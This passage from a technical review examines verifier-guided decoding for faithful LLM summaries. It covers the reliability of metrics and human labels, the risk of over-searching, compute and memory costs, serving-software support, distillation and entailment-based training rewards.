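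The best evidence against heavy omission is ROUGE-L on CNN/DM. The version they used measures both how much of the reference appears in the summary and how much of the summary appears in the reference. The CNN/DM references are mostly faithful, so a search that dropped important content should lower this score. The score rose by 0.9 points for the 1B Llama model and barely changed for the other generators. Lookahead also has direct human evidence, since Wan and colleagues' raters found its summaries the most informative.

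### How far the metrics can be trusted

Faithfulness metrics often disagree, as they did in Sridhar and Visser's results. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) combined nine collections of human labels and looked separately at summaries by BART and similar models. No metric was best on both news collections, CNN/DM and XSum. QuestEval classified 70% of the CNN/DM summaries correctly but only 60% of the XSum ones, where guessing would give 50%. DAE scored 65% on CNN/DM and 70% on XSum.

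*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested newer metrics, including a small version of MiniCheck and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They counted a summary as hard if this classifier confidently got it wrong. Every metric did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones, although MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini held up better than older metrics such as QuestEval.

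Next, they compared human corrections of errors in the summary with GPT-4 rewordings intended to keep the facts the same. A good metric should respond only to the corrections, but several responded strongly to both. MiniCheck often gave a sentence a lower score when it was reworded with a harmless negation, such as saying that a text's author "did not realize" a test was on another day instead of "mistakenly believed" it was on a certain day.

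Most of the metrics could also be inflated. Adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. Even phrases with no content raised scores on entailment-based and specially trained metrics, often by more than the difference between a less factual and a more factual summariser. Steering could therefore change a summary's MiniCheck score by changing its style, without affecting its faithfulness.

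GPT-4o-mini was much harder to mislead in this way, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to state something false. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one. It made the reverse mistake with unaltered articles in 0.2% of cases. A judge with this weakness might accept the correct but unsupported "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith.

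Harary and colleagues used larger or newer judges of the same two types. Since one type is sensitive to wording and the other to world knowledge, a gain on both is more credible than a gain on either alone. Smaller gains remain doubtful, especially outside news. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel descriptions and found that simple word overlap correlated with human judgements at 0.63, often better than more complex metrics.

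Recent language models make better judges. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human labels of factual consistency about 91% of the time. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compared 28 models and found that three different judges ranked them in similar orders. But ranking 28 models is easier than detecting a three-point difference between two versions of one model. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, that language-model judges are sensitive to the order of the source documents.

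### Errors in human judgements

Human labels are the usual standard for testing these metrics, but they contain errors too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how closely raters of news summaries agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts agreed with each other at 0.80 on consistency with the source, and the best language model agreed with them at 0.73. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was at most 0.25 on every quality they rated.

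Wan and colleagues used crowd workers, but only those who had passed a test in which they described the factual errors in three summaries. The interface highlighted the relevant passages of the article, but the typical worker spent just under a minute on each judgement, which leaves little time to check every detail.

People may also be too lenient with longer summaries. A summary is strictly unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five language models label each sentence of the summaries in four collections, then combined each summary's labels using either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives credit for supported sentences.

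Human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five models in the other two. People had labelled some summaries faithful even though all five models rejected at least one sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the rejected sentences and found 61 to be unfaithful. The sample is small, but it shows that some of the summaries people labelled faithful contain errors.

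This affects the choice of metric, because a lenient metric can match such labels better than a strict one can. It also affects how to read the MiniCheck score, which is itself an average over sentences. If errors were independent and every summary had three sentences, a rise from 87.9 to 90.8 would increase the share of summaries with no rejected sentence from 68% to 75%. Errors tend to cluster, so these figures are a rough guide.

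More annotators don't necessarily solve the problem. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues report in *STORYSUMM* that several people can agree a story summary is faithful while missing errors that are obvious once pointed out. People also mark errors in different places. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, the passages marked by two annotators overlapped with an F1 of only 0.34 in one round, and those marked by one of them and GPT-4o overlapped with an F1 of 0.19.

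### Searching too hard

As in reranking, the highest-scoring of many candidates is often one that the verifier has overrated. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse this effect for reasoning problems. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that the verifier adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The best score among the incorrect candidates is then inflated by about

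σ × √(2 × log(n − 1))

When this exceeds Δ, a search is expected to do more harm than good. Solving for n gives the largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, about eight when Δ is twice σ, and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore allows a much wider search. The limit is deliberately cautious, because real searches often have several correct candidates and keep more than one of them.

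Dalal and colleagues tested the theory on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They scored each reasoning step either by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under the generator, or with a verifier trained to recognise correct steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no search to a beam of width 4.

| Generator | Scored by perplexity | Scored by the trained verifier |
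|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |
| Llama 8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Qwen 7B | about 0 | +3.4 |

A trained verifier can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a small mathematics model with two verifiers trained on problems related to the MATH test. One estimated whether the latest step was correct, and the other predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

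| Test | No search | Beam search by step correctness | Beam search by predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 33.6 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2 | 38.0 | 55.0 |

Outside mathematics, steering by step correctness was worse than not searching. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a step which only restates the problem can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Steering by the predicted outcome avoided this problem in their tests. Summarisation has a similar risk, because a prefix verifier does not reward content and may favour a safe but uninformative opening.

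These experiments concern reasoning, and their searches choose among whole steps instead of single tokens, so the size of the effect may not carry over to summaries. Harary and colleagues' method is also partly protected against the effect. Because of the cut-off at 0.5, the search gains nothing by raising a prefix's entailment score from 0.6 to 0.99. An unfaithful prefix benefits from the verifier's mistakes only if they raise its score enough to reduce or avoid the penalty. The search also considers only tokens to which the generator assigns a fairly high probability, about six per prefix on average in the 1B experiment.

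MiniCheck scores were highest without the cut-off, but ROUGE-L fell and the summaries became visibly worse. The MiniCheck score can therefore keep rising while the summaries get worse. These results don't show whether the summaries also became less faithful, because no one checked them by hand.

Choosing less greedily may reduce the danger. Fadeeva and colleagues' own method samples a step from the generator and accepts it with a probability that depends on both verifiers. It averaged 63.1% accuracy over the five tests, compared with 53.6% for beam search with the same verifiers. Much of this advantage came from voting among several final answers, which raised beam search to 60.8%. Summaries have no single final answer to vote on, so only the smaller part of the advantage might transfer.

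### A more conclusive test

A better evaluation would compare the same generator with and without the penalty, on the same articles and with the same beam width. The researchers would fix all settings in advance using one automatic judge, then have people rate the results without knowing which method wrote which summary. The design would also need to address copying, omission and overlooked errors:

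- Raters would check individual claims instead of sentences, so that splitting a sentence could not raise the score. Cattan and colleagues report substantial agreement between annotators who located errors with their more structured method.
- Before giving a final label, raters would see possible errors flagged by several detectors unrelated to the verifier. This would help them find errors that they might otherwise miss.
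- Other raters would list the main points of each article beforehand and count how many the summary covers.
- The researchers would measure length and rephrasing, and compare steered summaries with unsteered ones that are equally long and equally abstractive.
- They would repeat the test at several penalty strengths and beam widths. If the automatic score kept rising while the human ratings fell, the search would be exploiting the verifier's mistakes.
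- Some of the documents would come from fields outside the verifier's training data, such as law or medicine.

The study would have to be larger than earlier ones. Suppose the 8B model's true rate of unsupported sentences on CNN/DM falls from 12.1% to 9.2%, as MiniCheck's scores imply. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 1,800 sentences from each method, or roughly 600 three-sentence summaries. It would need more if errors cluster within summaries, and fewer if comparing both methods on the same articles removes much of the variation. Wan and colleagues' human study used 200 articles from each collection.

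## What does steering cost in time, memory and access?

Steering slows generation because the verifier has to score many candidate prefixes for every token of the summary. The slowdown depends mainly on whether the search completes those prefixes before scoring them (lookahead). With a one-billion-parameter generator, Harary and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds per XSum summary without steering, 4.8 seconds with prefix scoring and 114 seconds with lookahead. Steering also takes extra memory and requires a kind of access to the generator that many commercial services don't give. Training the generator to imitate steered summaries avoids most of these drawbacks but keeps only part of the improvement.

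### Counting the work

If the search keeps B prefixes, considers M next tokens for each, and writes a summary of T tokens, prefix scoring takes B × M × T verifier checks, one per candidate. Each check adds a single token to text the verifier has already processed.

With lookahead, the generator has to complete each candidate. After t tokens, a completion needs about T − t more, so the number of extra tokens is

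B × M × [(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 0] ≈ B × M × T² / 2

The table gives the totals for a beam width of 3, six candidates per prefix and a summary of 60 tokens.

| Work | Formula | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search: tokens the generator processes | B × T | 180 |
| Prefix scoring: extra one-token checks by the verifier | B × M × T | 1,080 |
| Lookahead: extra tokens the generator writes | B × M × T² / 2 | 32,400 |

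Doubling a summary's length doubles the number of prefix checks but quadruples the number of lookahead tokens. Lookahead also requires running the verifier on 1,080 completed summaries.

The search then discards these summaries, although each is complete and has a faithfulness score. Wan and colleagues suggest storing them so that the search could output a good one directly. Stopping each completion after ten tokens would also save work by limiting the generator to 10,800 extra tokens, but the verifier would again have to score unfinished text.

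### Why each prefix check is cheap

A prefix check is cheap only if the verifier doesn't have to reread the article. MiniTruePrefixes processes the article first and then the summary prefix, from left to right, so a new token at the end changes nothing that it has calculated for the earlier tokens. The program can store those results in what is known as a key-value cache:

1. Process the article once and store the results.
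2. For each candidate, process only the new token and read off the entailment probability.
3. When the search has chosen a token, add its results to the cache and continue from there.

For a 500-token article, the 1,080 checks in the example would require processing about 570,000 tokens without a cache and about 1,600 with one. A verifier such as BERT can't use such a cache, because its representation of each word also depends on the words that follow.

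Harary and colleagues estimate the remaining cost from a standard approximation, in which a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Their smallest Llama generator and the verifier each have about 1.23 billion parameters. With six checks for every token in a beam, the total in billions of operations is

2 × 1.23 + 6 × (2 × 1.23) = 17.22

The generator alone needs 2.46, so steering multiplies the computation by seven. By the same formula, steering would nearly double the computation for an eight-billion-parameter generator.

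The measured slowdown is much smaller than sevenfold. A GPU that generates one text at a time spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, leaving some of its computing capacity idle. Harary and colleagues ran the verifier with vLLM, a program for running language models that can score many candidates together and fetch the parameters once for all of them. They credit both this batching and the cache for the smaller slowdown, but they also say the sevenfold estimate already assumes a cache, so batching is the likelier explanation.

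### Measured times

Harary and colleagues timed the methods on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. The table gives the average number of seconds per summary.

| Generator | Method | XSum | CNN/DM | Slowdown on XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | no steering | 1.74 | 1.93 | |
| Llama 1B | prefix scoring | 4.84 | 5.67 | 2.8× |
| Llama 1B | context-aware decoding | 13.3 | 20.0 | 7.6× |
| Llama 1B | lookahead | 114.1 | 158.9 | 66× |
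| Llama 3B | no steering | 3.10 | 4.46 | |
| Llama 3B | prefix scoring | 5.43 | 7.18 | 1.8× |
| Llama 8B | no steering | 5.30 | 6.76 | |
| Llama 8B | prefix scoring | 7.23 | 9.20 | 1.4× |

The relative slowdown shrinks as the generator grows because the verifier stays the same size. In an appendix, Harary and colleagues report a 2.4x slowdown for the 1B generator, but their timings imply 2.8x on XSum and 2.9x on CNN/DM. They don't explain the discrepancy. Part of the slowdown may also come from beam search, if the unsteered runs didn't use it.

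Context-aware decoding took 7.6 times as long as ordinary generation, which is surprising because predicting each token twice should take only roughly twice as long. A less optimised program is a likely cause, so the timing is weak evidence that context-aware decoding is inherently slower than prefix scoring. The gap between lookahead and prefix scoring is more convincing, because the two methods also differ greatly in the number of operations they need.

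These times probably come from a GPU working on one summary at a time. At 114 and 159 seconds per summary, lookahead alone would have taken about 190 hours for the 5,000 test articles. Harary and colleagues report only about 45 GPU hours for generating all the summaries in their experiments, so they may have processed many articles in parallel for the full runs. A busy server also works in parallel, which leaves less idle capacity for the verifier. The slowdown there could be closer to the increase in arithmetic, which is sevenfold for a 1B generator and twofold for an 8B one.

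Running a larger generator can be a better use of time than steering a smaller one. The unsteered 3B model was faster than the steered 1B model on both collections, and both automatic judges rated it more faithful. Steering the smallest model therefore makes sense mainly when memory is limited. Even then the memory saving is modest, because the 1B model and its verifier together have about three quarters as many parameters as the 3B model.

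### Memory

*PrefixNLI* claims in its abstract that the steered 3B model matches the 8B model's running time with half the memory. The timings support the claim about running time, since the steered 3B model was only 2% slower on XSum and 6% slower on CNN/DM. Harary and colleagues give no memory measurements, but the sizes of the models make the claim about memory plausible for short articles. The table assumes two bytes per parameter and per cached number, and one cached copy of the document per model.

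| | 3B generator with 1B verifier | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.4 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Memory for parameters | 8.9 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Cache for a 2,000-token document | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Cache for a 32,000-token document | 4.7 GB | 4.2 GB |

The steered pair needs about 56% as much memory as the 8B model for the short document and about 67% for the long one. The saving is smaller for the long document because the pair stores the document twice, once for each model. Steering a given generator always takes more memory than running it alone. For the 8B model, the verifier adds about 15% to the parameter count.

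Contrasting two predictions from the same model requires a second cache but no second model. Grounded Decoding, the question-answering method by Shihab and colleagues, runs the generator on two prompts, one with the question and one with only the retrieved documents. Each new token therefore needs an extra pass. For an 8B generator, that pass takes about as much arithmetic as six checks by a 1B verifier.

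### Long documents and different tokenisers

The estimate of 2N operations per token leaves out most of the work of attention, in which the model compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Harary and colleagues give the fuller formula as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. MiniTruePrefixes has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. With 2,048 tokens of context, the longest input in its training, attention adds about 5% to the cost of a check. With 32,000 tokens, it adds about 85%.

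If the generator and verifier use the same tokeniser, the program can pass each new token straight to the verifier. Otherwise, it has to convert the prefix back to text and retokenise it for the verifier. The new token may change how the last few characters are split, in which case the verifier can reuse its cache only up to the first token that changed.

Harary and colleagues tested this case with OLMo generators. On XSum, steering raised the time per summary from 2.65 to 6.62 seconds for the 1B model and from 7.43 to 10.63 seconds for the 7B model. These slowdowns, by factors of 2.5 and 1.4, are close to those for Llama. But the verifier added more seconds per summary than it did for Llama models of similar size, even though the search considered fewer candidates. Extra tokenisation work or longer summaries could explain this.

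### Access to the generator

The penalty rule changes the generator's logits, so Harary and colleagues limit their method to open models and others that users can run themselves. In principle, the search needs less access, because it considers at most 20 tokens per prefix. A service would only have to return the most probable tokens with their probabilities and let the user continue from any chosen prefix. The penalty works equally well on log-probabilities, because they differ from logits by the same amount for every candidate.

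Steering through such a service would still be awkward. A 60-token summary with a beam width of 3 would need up to 180 requests, and the delays between requests could easily take longer than the verifier's checks. Reranking therefore remains more practical for most commercial models.

Steering can still be difficult with an open model, because the fastest serving programs focus on generating one continuation at a time. vLLM used to let each request supply its own function for changing logits, but its current engine accepts only functions that the operator loads at startup. The engine still supports prefix caching, which the verifier needs.

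vLLM also still offers beam search, but in code outside the main engine. This creates a trap for anyone who adds the penalty as a logits function. By default, the engine reports probabilities from before any such function has acted, so a beam search that ranks prefixes by the reported values would probably ignore the penalty. The operator can switch the engine to report the adjusted values, or write a separate search that applies the penalty itself. Models with a separate encoder, such as BART, face a further cost, since vLLM's beam search currently runs the encoder again for every new beam.

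TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for running language models, supports both beam search and custom logits functions. According to NVIDIA's *Sampling*, however, users must turn off two features that speed up generation before they can use beam search. Dynamo, a system for running models across many GPUs, is more restrictive. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, Dynamo limits custom functions with TensorRT-LLM to one request at a time and a beam width of 1, which rules out steered beam search.

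Some programs are losing support for beam search, but SGLang, another open-source program, added it in version 0.5.19, according to Daily News' *SGLang v0.5.19 Released with New Model Support and Performance Optimizations*. SGLang's beam search does not yet work with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check.

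### Paying once, by distillation

A developer can avoid these costs at the time of use by training the generator to write as if something were steering it. Wan and colleagues did this by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output. Their teacher was a BART summariser with lookahead or ranking. The student was another BART model of the same size, which they trained on the original references and the teacher's summaries with equal weight:

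loss = loss on the reference summary + λ × loss on the teacher's summary, with λ = 1

After training, the student writes by greedy decoding, with no verifier and no beam. The table gives the results on XSum.

| Method | DAE errors (lower is better) | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 65.4 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 0.39 |
| Teacher with lookahead | 52.5 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 3.00 |
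| Its student | 58.0 | 37.9 | 36.5 | 0.49 |
| Teacher with ranking | 56.3 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 0.77 |
| Its student | 58.8 | 37.5 | 36.6 | 0.47 |

A student model trained on lookahead's summaries was six times as fast as lookahead and kept 57% of its reduction in DAE errors. Neither improved FactCC. A student trained on summaries from ranking was almost as good, even though ranking itself was much less faithful than lookahead. Ranking also took only a quarter of the time to write the training summaries.

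Lookahead took about eight times as long as greedy decoding in Wan and colleagues' experiment, compared with 66 times as long as ordinary generation in Harary and colleagues'. Lookahead's running time grows with the square of the summary's length, and BART's XSum summaries are single sentences. Wan and colleagues also completed only five candidates per prefix and used a fast scorer.

The lookahead teacher must first write the student's training summaries, which would take 170 hours for XSum's about 204,000 training articles at 3.00 seconds each. The student saves 2.51 seconds per summary compared with lookahead, so it would have to write roughly 240,000 summaries to make up that time, not counting the time spent training it. Distillation therefore makes more sense for a service that summarises many similar documents than for a small collection.

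Wan and colleagues also repeated the process, using each student as the next teacher and ranking its summaries. The student's DAE error rate was below the original teacher's by the second round (54.0% against 56.3%) and fell to 45.9% by the fifth, still with greedy decoding. Over the five rounds, ROUGE-L fell from 36.6 to 33.6, which may reflect lost content and not just fewer hallucinations. The human raters did not judge the students' summaries, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement is real.

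### Entailment as a training reward

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's score in training more directly. The generator writes a summary, an entailment model scores it, and training raises the probability of summaries that score well. Roit and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. The resulting summaries were more faithful, more concise and better focused on important content, by both automatic metrics and human ratings. The paper also examines the risk that a model rewarded for entailment will copy more or leave more out.

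Harary and colleagues explain that their entailment model could judge only complete text, so the generator received its reward at the end of the summary and zero for every earlier token. If a 60-token summary contains one wrong name, the low reward doesn't indicate which token caused it, so training requires many examples to identify the error.

A prefix verifier could locate the error. Harary and colleagues propose rewards for individual tokens as future work, without specifying a formula. One simple version would reward each token by the change it makes to the entailment probability:

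rₜ = p(y₁ … yₜ) − p(y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the probability falls from 0.9 for "Former goalkeeper" to 0.1 for "Former goalkeeper Jeremy", the name gets a reward of −0.8. A summary's rewards add up to its final score minus its starting score, so adding harmless tokens couldn't raise the total.

Training on a verifier's scores also builds the verifier's mistakes into the generator. For instance, a generator trained on MiniTruePrefixes' scores might learn to avoid legitimate inferences altogether. With steering, a user can lower the penalty or replace the verifier, whereas a trained generator would need retraining. More recently, Ye and colleagues trained summarisers on preferences from several imperfect metrics, which reduces dependence on any one metric's errors.

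### Checking only at selected points

Most tokens in a summary are unlikely to introduce a new factual error, so a search could save time by checking only some of them. Harary and colleagues suggest running the verifier at punctuation marks or when the generator is uncertain. In the earlier example, checking one step in five would cut the candidate checks from 1,080 to 216. The time spent would fall by a smaller proportion, because the verifier would still have to process the tokens in between, though it could do so in one batch.

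Punctuation marks are convenient places to run the entailment check because the text before them is more likely to form a complete claim. But by the time a sentence beginning "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" reaches a comma, the beam may have lost the correct name, so the search would also need a way to go back. The generator's uncertainty gives an earlier warning, since van der Poel and colleagues found that it is higher where hallucinations begin. A check triggered by uncertainty would still miss errors that the generator makes confidently.

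Harary and colleagues' method limits the number of candidate tokens, which saves some verifier checks. If the generator gives one token a probability of at least 0.9, that token is the only candidate, so the verifier makes one check for that prefix. It makes up to 20 when the probability is spread widely across tokens.

The method in *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates several complete answers and ranks them with a reward model, a verifier that scores overall quality. It keeps the best answers and discards the worst. For those in the middle, it scores the text at fixed intervals, finds the first point where the score drops, and rewrites only what follows. A summariser could replace the reward model with an entailment model, keeping the faithful beginning of a summary and rewriting the rest.

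Timings on mathematics problems show that verification can be slow even without a check at every token. The tests used a generator with eight billion parameters and a reward model with seven billion.

| Answers per problem | Total seconds | Seconds spent scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.21 | 1.29 | 54.4% |
| 50 | 18.07 | 6.98 | 61.1% |
| 100 | 29.76 | 13.53 | 64.0% |

In tests by Pu and colleagues, scoring took 18% of the time with ten answers and 45% with a hundred. The tests covered reasoning, question answering and instruction following, but not summarisation.

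The generator's internal state is a trigger that needs even less extra computation, because the generator has to calculate it anyway. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict whether the model is about to hallucinate, with over 70% accuracy, and intervenes only when it predicts a hallucination. *HALLUCANA* (Li, Dayanik and colleagues) also relies on internal signals and reports better biographies with less than a sixth of the computation, but its signals concern what the model learned in training, not what the document supports. A summariser could use such a signal to decide when to call an entailment model, but any hallucination the signal missed would go unchecked.
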